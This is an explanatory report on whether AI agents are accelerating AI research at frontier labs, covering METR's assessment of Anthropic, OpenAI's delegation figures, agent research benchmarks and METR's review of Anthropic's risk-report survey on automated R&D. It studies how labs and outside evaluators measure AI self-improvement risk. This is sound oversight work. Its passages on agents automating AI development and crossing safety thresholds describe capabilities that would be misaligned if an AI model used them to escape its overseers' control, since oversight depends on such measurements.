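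METR found in November that public models could finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a working week, more than ten times the length implied by OpenAI's figures. Part of this gap may come from differences between the people used for comparison, though the sandbox seems to overstate ability by a wide margin. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, and they have the same 5- to 18-fold advantage over newcomers that METR's engineers had in their own code, a task that takes an insider three hours could take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours, a range that includes a working week. The ratio comes from a small set of problems at one organisation, so it can't show that the sandbox isn't overstating ability, but it does show that an hour of human work in a sandbox may be a quite different amount of work from an hour in a lab.

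Success also varied by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers. Udinmwen describes the inference and serving jobs as complex coding tasks.

The 25% is surprising because agents have beaten experts at writing kernels, which is another way to make models run faster. But a kernel does one job, and a computer can time it in seconds. Serving code has to work with many other programs built on different assumptions, and a mistake may appear only under heavy use. A kernel benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to how often an agent can finish a job on a serving system.

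OpenAI's figures cover only the work researchers chose to delegate, which changes over time. If agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving jobs, and monitoring grew from a tenth of delegated work to half while serving made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% with no improvement in the model. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, which could hide some of the models' progress. OpenAI warned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability, and it used an updated method for the comparison with March. Better models probably explain much of the increase, because success rates rose in both length bands at a time when METR found rapid improvement on fixed tasks.

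For the same reason, 46% is probably higher than the rate for a random sample of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to do badly. A sandbox that tested only tasks suited to the agent would have the same bias, but the tester would know which tasks were left out.

OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", The Rundown AI reports. They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce important insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over the agents in ideas, though OpenAI still described humans as "central to AI development". In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to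 keep frontier agents for three months. If output were proportional to headcount, the remaining staff would have to be about 1.7 times as productive with agents as without them to make up for the loss. However, the question was hypothetical, and the respondents had come to rely on agents.

### Vague goals and open research questions

Much of the difficulty of real work is finding out what needs to be done. SWE-CoWork, a benchmark published in November 2026, tests this by putting agents in a simulated software company. It has 101 assignments, each in a different real code repository (Faisal 2026, *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*). Each assignment has 26 simulated colleagues, who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting pieces of the requirements. The best two of the 11 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether their changes fixed the problem,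 but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

The two percentages are closer than they seem. If an assignment has several independent requirements and an agent has a 63% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all of them 10% of the time when there are five and 6% of the time when there are six, so it can be fairly good at each part of a job and still rarely complete the whole. In a real company, a colleague might notice a missing requirement and have the agent add it, so the 8% is a better guide to how well the agent works alone than to how useful it is. The simulation also shows that colleagues can make work harder, because an agent may have to question 26 people to learn what they want, while most benchmarks provide written requirements.

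Research is vague in another way, because nobody knows beforehand which answer is right or which experiment would settle the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on this kind of work with "shadow evaluations". They chose two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't have learned the findings in training or found them online. They gave the agent a central question from each paper and had it write its own paper in answer. The original researchers, who had spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

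One project was to find out whether a language model's personality can be divided into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was to develop an alarm that would go off when a model for tabular data became less accurate on new data, but not when the data changed harmlessly. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each project, it had six days, $3,000 for inference, separate credits for chips and full web access. It could also create subagents (copies that handle part of a job) and submit drafts to several AI reviewers.

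The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the agent found and fixed the cause. Nine of 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors, so even people who study AI agents underestimated their ability to fix technical problems.

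The research went badly, with one paper scoring 2 (a rejection) and the other 1 (a strong rejection) on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early ideas, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personality had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such approach could work, a conclusion one human reviewer called "a huge leap".

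Criticism didn't help much. The AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing subagents never recommended acceptance. But the serious flaws appeared in long lists of minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A human supervisor might have helped by saying which criticisms mattered and telling the agent to start again. Nobody tried this, so it's unclear whether the agents would have done better.

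Both agents also finished with more than half their inference budget unused. The same model had made use of a larger budget in METR's NanoGPT runs, where a fixed score showed that further work was improving the result. Without such a score, the agents seem to have had little basis for deciding whether to continue, change direction or stop, so a lab's larger budget would have been of little use to them.

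Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. Unlike the earlier agent, which had relied almost entirely on synthetic changes, it found a real dataset, but its experiments were still too small and it produced no new contribution.

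Two projects are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released expert reviews and logs so that others could check their reading of the results. Labs now have much stronger models, and METR's tests suggest that models' judgement is improving, so the scores may be out of date. The contrast between good engineering and poor research is more convincing than the scores, because OpenAI's interviewees describe a similar contrast with newer models in a real lab.

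A sandbox that scores only research proposals can overstate a model's ability. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a test in which reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas but less feasible. When experts carried out the ideas, the AI's advantage in novelty disappeared and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The test used models from 2024 and 2025, and the survey found no later results for it.

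How much these weaknesses limit a frontier lab depends on how much of its progress needs open-ended research and how much comes from improving scores on well-defined measures. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the split. If most progress comes from improving such scores, an agent that can't write a good NeurIPS paper could still speed up a lab a great deal.

### A failure that takes five minutes to correct

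Staff help makes the gap between sandbox and lab performance hard to interpret, because it can turn an agent's failure into a success without making the agent better at working alone. For example, a researcher might spend 10 minutes writing instructions for an agent to test whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small model, a task that would take a researcher four hours. The agent works for 90 minutes but uses an old version of the test data because two folders have nearly the same name. Without help, it would run for another hour and report a wrong answer.

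Instead, the researcher notices that the starting score doesn't match last week's and spends five minutes telling the agent which folder to use. The agent finishes an hour later, and the researcher checks the result in 15 minutes. The table compares this with the alternatives, assuming the researcher redoes the task by hand if the agent fails.

| | Researcher alone | Agent fails, researcher redoes the task | Agent with a five-minute correction |
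|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes without help | – | No | No |
| Researcher's working time | 4 hours | 4 hours 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time until the answer is ready | 4 hours | 6 hours 55 minutes | 3 hours |

An autonomy measure counts both of the last two columns as failures. The second column takes slightly more of the researcher's time than working without AI, while the third takes an eighth as much. But the third produces the answer only 1.3 times as fast as working by hand. If the researcher had been in meetings for two hours when the agent needed help, the answer would have arrived an hour later than by hand, although the saving in working time would be the same.

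The effect is also large across many tasks. Suppose agents finish 46% of such tasks alone and researchers redo the rest by hand. If each task also needs 25 minutes of instructions and checking, the average researcher time per task falls from four hours to about two hours and 35 minutes, a 1.6-fold gain. If researchers can rescue half of the failures with a five-minute correction, the average falls to about an hour and a half, a 2.6-fold gain, even though agents still finish only 46% of the tasks alone.

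Poor output from the agent can cancel the time saved by delegating. If researchers had to spend two hours checking and tidying the output instead of 15 minutes, delegation without any rescues would take about four hours and 20 minutes per task. Complaints about slop therefore matter even when the success rate is rising. Checking may also help explain the slowdown METR found in 2025, since it uses up more of the possible saving on a task of an hour or two than on a day-long task.

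The assumption that people can rescue half of the failures is invented, but correctable failures are common. In 2024, METR patched mistakes in ten failed GPT-4o runs, and the agent then succeeded in four of them, though this is a tiny sample from an old model. More recently, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reported from OpenAI's September figures that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. If exactly half of successes need help, the total success rate is twice the unaided rate. OpenAI's unaided rate of 35% in October would then mean about 70% with help, although the two figures cover different periods and OpenAI had changed its method.

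Human intervention doesn't always mean that the model needed help. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude found the fault in a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. A strict count of tasks finished without help might exclude this one, although the engineer only gave permission. Anthropic uses a looser measure, under which Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. By the company's estimate, the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. That estimate depends partly on Claude's own ratings and can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%.

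Even OpenAI's unaided successes include some human help, because a researcher decided that each task was worth doing. Someone who sets a good direction can make an agent very productive on work it would never have started on its own. In the shadow evaluations, the agents got a question but no hint about how to answer it, and most of their problems came from choices that a senior colleague would normally make or at least review.

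The need for human help also limits how many agents a lab can usefully run. In the example, the agent works for two and a half hours and uses half an hour of the researcher's time. OpenAI reported 46 agent-hours per researcher per day in November. If all of those hours went to tasks like this one, each researcher would spend about nine hours a day instructing, correcting and checking agents. At that point, a lab would gain little from more agents until they needed less help, so autonomy eventually matters for acceleration as well.

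### Which tasks a sandbox understates or overstates

A sandbox is most likely to understate performance when the agent lacks a small piece of knowledge that someone in the lab has and people can quickly check the result. In repairing a data pipeline, for example, an outside tester who had never seen the code might need an hour to find the wrong folder that a lab researcher spotted in five minutes, and most standard tests would give no help. Watching training runs is probably another example, since an agent can learn what trouble looks like from a lab's logs of past failures. Writing kernels for a private chip should also go better with the chip's documentation and a colleague who knows its quirks.

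A test is most likely to overstate an agent's ability when its designers have already done the hard part by choosing the problem, deciding what counts as success and supplying a working program. An agent that does well on such a test may still be poor at designing an evaluation, judging whether an experiment is large enough or giving up on a bad idea. Tests are also likely to overstate how well an agent can change large shared systems. Its code may pass every test in a small repository but conflict with unwritten requirements, or be so untidy that engineers have to rewrite it.

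It is harder to say whether long projects raise or lower performance. Agents working alone tend to make a wrong choice early and build on it for days, which a benchmark of short tasks would miss. With a good supervisor, the same agents might do much better than a long sandboxed test implies. If the danger threshold is about replacing researchers, tests on clean, self-contained tasks will often overstate capability. If it is about the lab's pace, a task finished with staff help should count as a success minus the time the help took, so a test that records only unaided completion will often understate capability.

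A tester could get both measures from one set of runs by recording how long a knowledgeable person takes to fix each failed run. This would mainly require the helpers' time, but for tasks in private code, usually only the lab's own staff know enough to do this quickly.

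## Whether internal use has sped up AI progress

A lab could hand half its work to agents without improving its models any faster, if that work wasn't what limited progress. Testing for a speed-up therefore requires measuring how quickly the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current speed-up comes from AI.

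### What METR examined at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR that includes measurements from initial training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

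The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models that Anthropic has not released, which an outside tester could not have scored.

METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15 points a year. As dprkay notes, a steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a slope twice as steep means that time horizons double in about half the time.

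The 95% confidence interval for the speedup runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Across that wider range, Anthropic would now need between about 11 months and about four months to make a year's worth of its old progress. METR judged "around twice" most likely but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

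The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise was only a correction and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case including their scores distorts the comparison and 1.9 is the better estimate for Anthropic. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

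### Why METR ruled out training compute

Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies train them with more computing power. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, and growth at the same rate would have kept the scores rising at the old pace, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster. METR saw the company's figures for training compute and was confident that faster growth did not explain the acceleration.

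An outsider could not have ruled this out, because outsiders see the models' scores but not what went into the models. Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models that a sudden increase in training compute looks like the obvious cause, and dprkay found it hard not to assume one. dprkay suggests that METR's statement could fit the scores if Mythos Preview used about as much compute as the existing trend predicted and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less.

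The finding concerns how fast total training compute grew. Anthropic could still have changed how it used that compute, for example by moving more of it to reinforcement learning, or increased the compute available for experiments. It could also have hired faster, although METR reviewed headcount data too.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The natural reading is that AI contributed 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else contributed 0.18. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

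The share could also be multiplicative, with AI and the other causes each multiplying the pace. AI's factor would then be 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7, so the choice of definition makes almost no difference here. The result depends much more on which index analysis is used. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would be about 1.1 at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 with all developers included, and 2.5 at the top.

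The 80% figure also applies to the current acceleration, while the 1.9 figure is an average since October 2025. METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. The 1.7 figure therefore describes Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 better than it describes the whole year before.

All these figures compare Anthropic with its own past. Another comparison is with how fast the company would be today without its AI tools. On the additive reading, its pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.2, so AI now makes it about 1.6 times as fast. That estimate is slightly too low because AI was already helping a little during the earlier period. If AI had contributed a tenth of the old pace, the figure would be about 1.8.

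Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Outsiders can still ask whether the 80% figure fits what else they know about Anthropic.

### What public models would have shown

The assessment directly tests the lab baseline, because someone without access to Anthropic can look for the same acceleration in public models, and most of it is visible there. Mowshowitz compares METR's estimate of 1.9 with an earlier one of about 1.7, which came from Anthropic's documentation for a Haiku model, before METR added the latest internal models. The earlier estimate already contained more than three-quarters of the acceleration (about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024,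 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist sees a roughly twofold change of slope in late 2025 in Epoch's ordinary index, which outsiders can calculate without Anthropic's help.

Public models are less useful for showing the kind of acceleration, because only the unreleased models are evidence against a single jump at Mythos Preview. Even those are consistent with a jump combined with a steeper trend. When dprkay left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and allowed for a jump, the slope after it was 1.63 times the slope before. Starting the new trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the early Mythos Preview, raised the ratio to 1.69.

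AECI scores also suggest how much the internal models differ from public ones. Two internal models, Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6–1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay infers that they are versions of the same underlying models as the public ones. A tester with the public models was missing very little by not having these two, but Model 4, another unreleased model in METR's graph, scored much higher.

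A capable outsider could therefore have found that Anthropic was speeding up, and roughly by how much. But ruling out training compute as the cause and estimating AI's share of the speedup required data from inside the company. This supports using the lab baseline to explain why progress is faster more than to measure how fast it is.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic published data on its own coding in *When AI builds itself*, the first report from the Anthropic Institute, its group for studying AI's effects on society. The report found that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

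Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Much of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If nobody would have done it, the fixes didn't save Anthropic that much research time.

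METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more research an eightfold increase in code represents. His simplest model is:

researcher uplift = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, researchers produce 2.8 times as much as before. The model assumes that AI doesn't speed up their other work.

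The estimated uplift depends little on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If they are poor substitutes, researchers will have moved much of their time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require coding to be more than 20 times as fast, which would leave far more time for other work. If they are good substitutes, researchers will be spending most of their time coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

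The increase is also evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold increase means researchers either can get some value from extra code or are writing a lot of code with little value.

Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code of little use. Kwa has seen people at METR build web pages and diagrams they would never have made by hand. He estimates the overall uplift at about 2.5, though some of his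 colleagues disagree.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in March 2026. The median estimate among 130 members of its research teams was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's 2025 trial showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

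### From faster researchers to faster progress

Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up model progress by the same factor, because researchers also need compute for experiments and part of each model's improvement comes from more training compute instead of better methods. Cotra argues from the role of training compute that AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers by much more than the headline figure. If models improve twice as fast with no change in the growth of training compute, methods must be improving about 2.5–3 times as fast. That range implies that methods supply between half and two-thirds of progress.

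The same reasoning can also work in reverse, using Anthropic's code to estimate progress in its models. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. With compute fixed, the research speed-up equals the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's code figures and then adjusts for the part of progress that comes from training compute.

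| Quarter | Code per person, compared with 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Speed of model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4–1.5 |

The last column is well below the 1.7 that METR's figures imply for AI alone, and discounting long or useless code would lower it further. But it leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, and it stops in June, before Anthropic's staff had the models they were using when METR visited. The code figures are consistent with a large contribution from AI, but that contribution reaches 80% of the acceleration only if the non-coding help and newer models make up the difference.

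For AI alone to produce the 1.7-fold increase, researchers would need to be roughly four to six times as productive as they were without it. Cotra, working from a full doubling, gets four to nine, then raises this to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new improvement takes more work than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times with the internal models, but such reports are unreliable, so the agreement is weak evidence. Ten is about four times Kwa's estimate for the spring, so either the gains grew very quickly over the summer or one of the calculations is wrong.

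### How much of the work Claude leads

By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, three times as many as OpenAI used in its Navier–Stokes run. Pistillo and colleagues quote this figure from the Anthropic Institute's second report. The figure does not measure how much useful work the agents did. If they spent 80% of their time waiting for people, as Anthropic reports for Claude sessions, about 6,000 would be active at once.

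The second report also rates how far AI has taken over each part of the work, using six automation levels that run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). The middle of the scale matters most at present. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a job under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. Above AL3, Claude leads the work.

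More than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development work had reached AL3 or higher, including the 26% that Claude led in August. So for roughly two-thirds of the work, AI did large pieces but people still made the decisions.

By Amdahl's law, the 26% alone can't explain METR's result. Even if that work took no time, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a 1.7-fold speed-up would have to come from the larger share in which people and AI work closely together, and a test of autonomous ability would not count much of that share.

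In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolates from the rise from under 1% in February to 26% in August. He calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads, which is most likely to be wrong for research judgement.

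The institute's first report has some evidence on Claude's judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

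In another experiment, agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An agent can therefore far outperform human researchers on a problem without improving the lab's products.

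### Objections to METR's estimate

The most serious objection is that Anthropic sped up for a reason that has little to do with coding agents. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in slope in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused it. Anthropic's models changed slope in late 2025 rather than in 2024, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

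The industry-wide figures fit this account. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models. If AI-assisted research had then doubled the pace again, the best models should now be improving at nearly four times the original rate, and nostalgebraist sees no sign of that. A late change at Anthropic would also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, since those companies had already sped up.

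METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration, and that only the current pace is mostly due to AI. The code figures support that order of events, since AI-written code could explain only a small part of a near-doubling in the last quarter of 2025. But they are also puzzling, because if AI's contribution grew steadily through 2026 while the total pace stayed at 1.9, the other causes must have faded by just enough to offset that growth.

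dprkay has a simpler explanation: the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. A straight line through a small number of models would hide such a change. It would also mean that the choice of October 2025 as the break date matters less than the decision to fit one line to everything after it. On this view, METR's estimate is too high for the year as a whole but about right for the present.

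Anthropic's researchers disagree about the causes too. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor, and the other called it one of the two biggest. Another researcher preferred an explanation that the public version redacts, describing it only as a factor other than AI. Hiring could explain faster progress only if the research staff grew faster than before or became much better, but readers of the report can't check whether either happened.

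A further weakness is that the index consists of benchmarks. Labs may train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and benchmark writers choose tasks that current models find difficult. dprkay suggests that this could produce straight lines on the index however fast the models were really improving. Results also depend on the test. Epoch AI found faster improvement on three measures but no acceleration on a fourth, which was based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, which would limit models that benefit from trying many times.

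METR's main reply is to limit its claim to well-specified tasks. This limit matters because agents are weakest on vague, open-ended work. A company's models could improve twice as fast at tasks with clear answers but much more slowly at deciding what to research. METR also had other internal evidence of acceleration, which Cotra describes as wide-ranging, but Anthropic redacted it.

Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it offers little help in judging whether AI progress has sped up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic had become a bigger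 part of the total.

The next year of scores should help separate the explanations. A lab can't keep raising the share of training compute it spends on reinforcement learning, and dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. Anthropic's pace should therefore level off or fall back if the shift to reasoning models caused the acceleration. If AI help caused it, the pace should hold or increase as the models improve. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

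The estimate also covers only one company. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily as well, but if nostalgebraist is right about the slopes, OpenAI's models are now improving more slowly than Anthropic's. Heavy internal use may therefore produce different results at different labs, or Anthropic may have other advantages. A similar assessment of OpenAI would help show which explanation is right.

### Comparison with earlier forecasts

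METR's result was higher than most informed people had expected. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3 for 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If Greenblatt meant AI's own contribution, his forecast should be compared with the 1.7 figure for AI alone, which is an increase over the old pace at least twice as large as he predicted. When the index includes all developers' models, AI's contribution is about 1.3, at the top of his range. Whether his forecast was wrong therefore depends on which version of the index is right.

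His forecast followed from a much lower estimate of how much AI was helping researchers. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put the uplift at about 1.55x, with low confidence, and said well-informed Anthropic employees would probably put it closer to 1.5x than 4x. A 1.55x uplift makes research about 1.3 times as fast, according to the formula Kwa cites.

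Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up rose over the same months. In April, it described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. In August, it acknowledged a significant speed-up in its public risk report but put it at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR later judged that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

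## Whether outsiders can check evidence from inside a lab

If conditions inside a lab are the baseline, the lab becomes the main source of evidence about itself. Unlike with a public benchmark, the lab decides which models, records and staff an evaluator sees, and often what the evaluator can publish.

The company also has an interest in the result. A low estimate of acceleration can postpone costly safeguards, while a high one may attract investors. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published its estimate of the company's speed-up, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Readers therefore can't correct for the company's bias by assuming that its published figures are always too low or always too high.

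### Anthropic's survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

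The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. METR rightly considered this a more serious problem than the small sample. If Anthropic had asked 1,000 employees and they had all chosen the lowest answer, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0 to just under 50%.

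METR also doubted that staff could judge AI's effect on their work accurately, especially when they had to guess what a model they had barely used could do with better tools. The survey's wording may have influenced their answers too. Anthropic told respondents that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in ASL-4", a level in its safety policy that requires stronger safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

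Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or rated the model lower on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected to Anthropic counting this as a no.

One answer hardly changes the total, but the follow-up procedure could have biased the total more. Anthropic checked only the alarming answers, so it would not have contacted an employee who misread the question and wrongly chose "unlikely". METR found no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

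Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic treated evidence against full automation as enough to show that the risk was low. METR pointed out that AI could still speed up progress enormously if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. By August, Anthropic had acknowledged a significant speed-up even though Claude led only about a quarter of its AI research and development.

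METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. By May, the model had been public for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had automated any important field of research. METR's own tests also suggested that it couldn't. If METR had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

In this case, outside evidence supported a claim that the lab's own evidence could not support. That counts in favor of standard tests, but some of the outside evidence came from months of public use, which can't help evaluate an unreleased model. Neither the risk report nor METR's review covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February.

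### What people report about their own productivity

A larger survey can still be wrong if people misjudge how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

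Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she finishes her usual work in 25 hours and spends the other 15 building data displays that would have taken 60 hours by hand. That week's work would have taken 100 hours without AI, so she is 2.5 times as fast. But if the displays are worth only as much as 10 hours of her usual work, the value of her output has risen by 25%. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have been answering its surveys in terms of speed. If so, their answers would overstate AI's contribution to research.

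Of all the groups, METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value. They may have been more realistic because they knew about METR's 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. Or they may have overcorrected and underestimated their gains. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was far from random.

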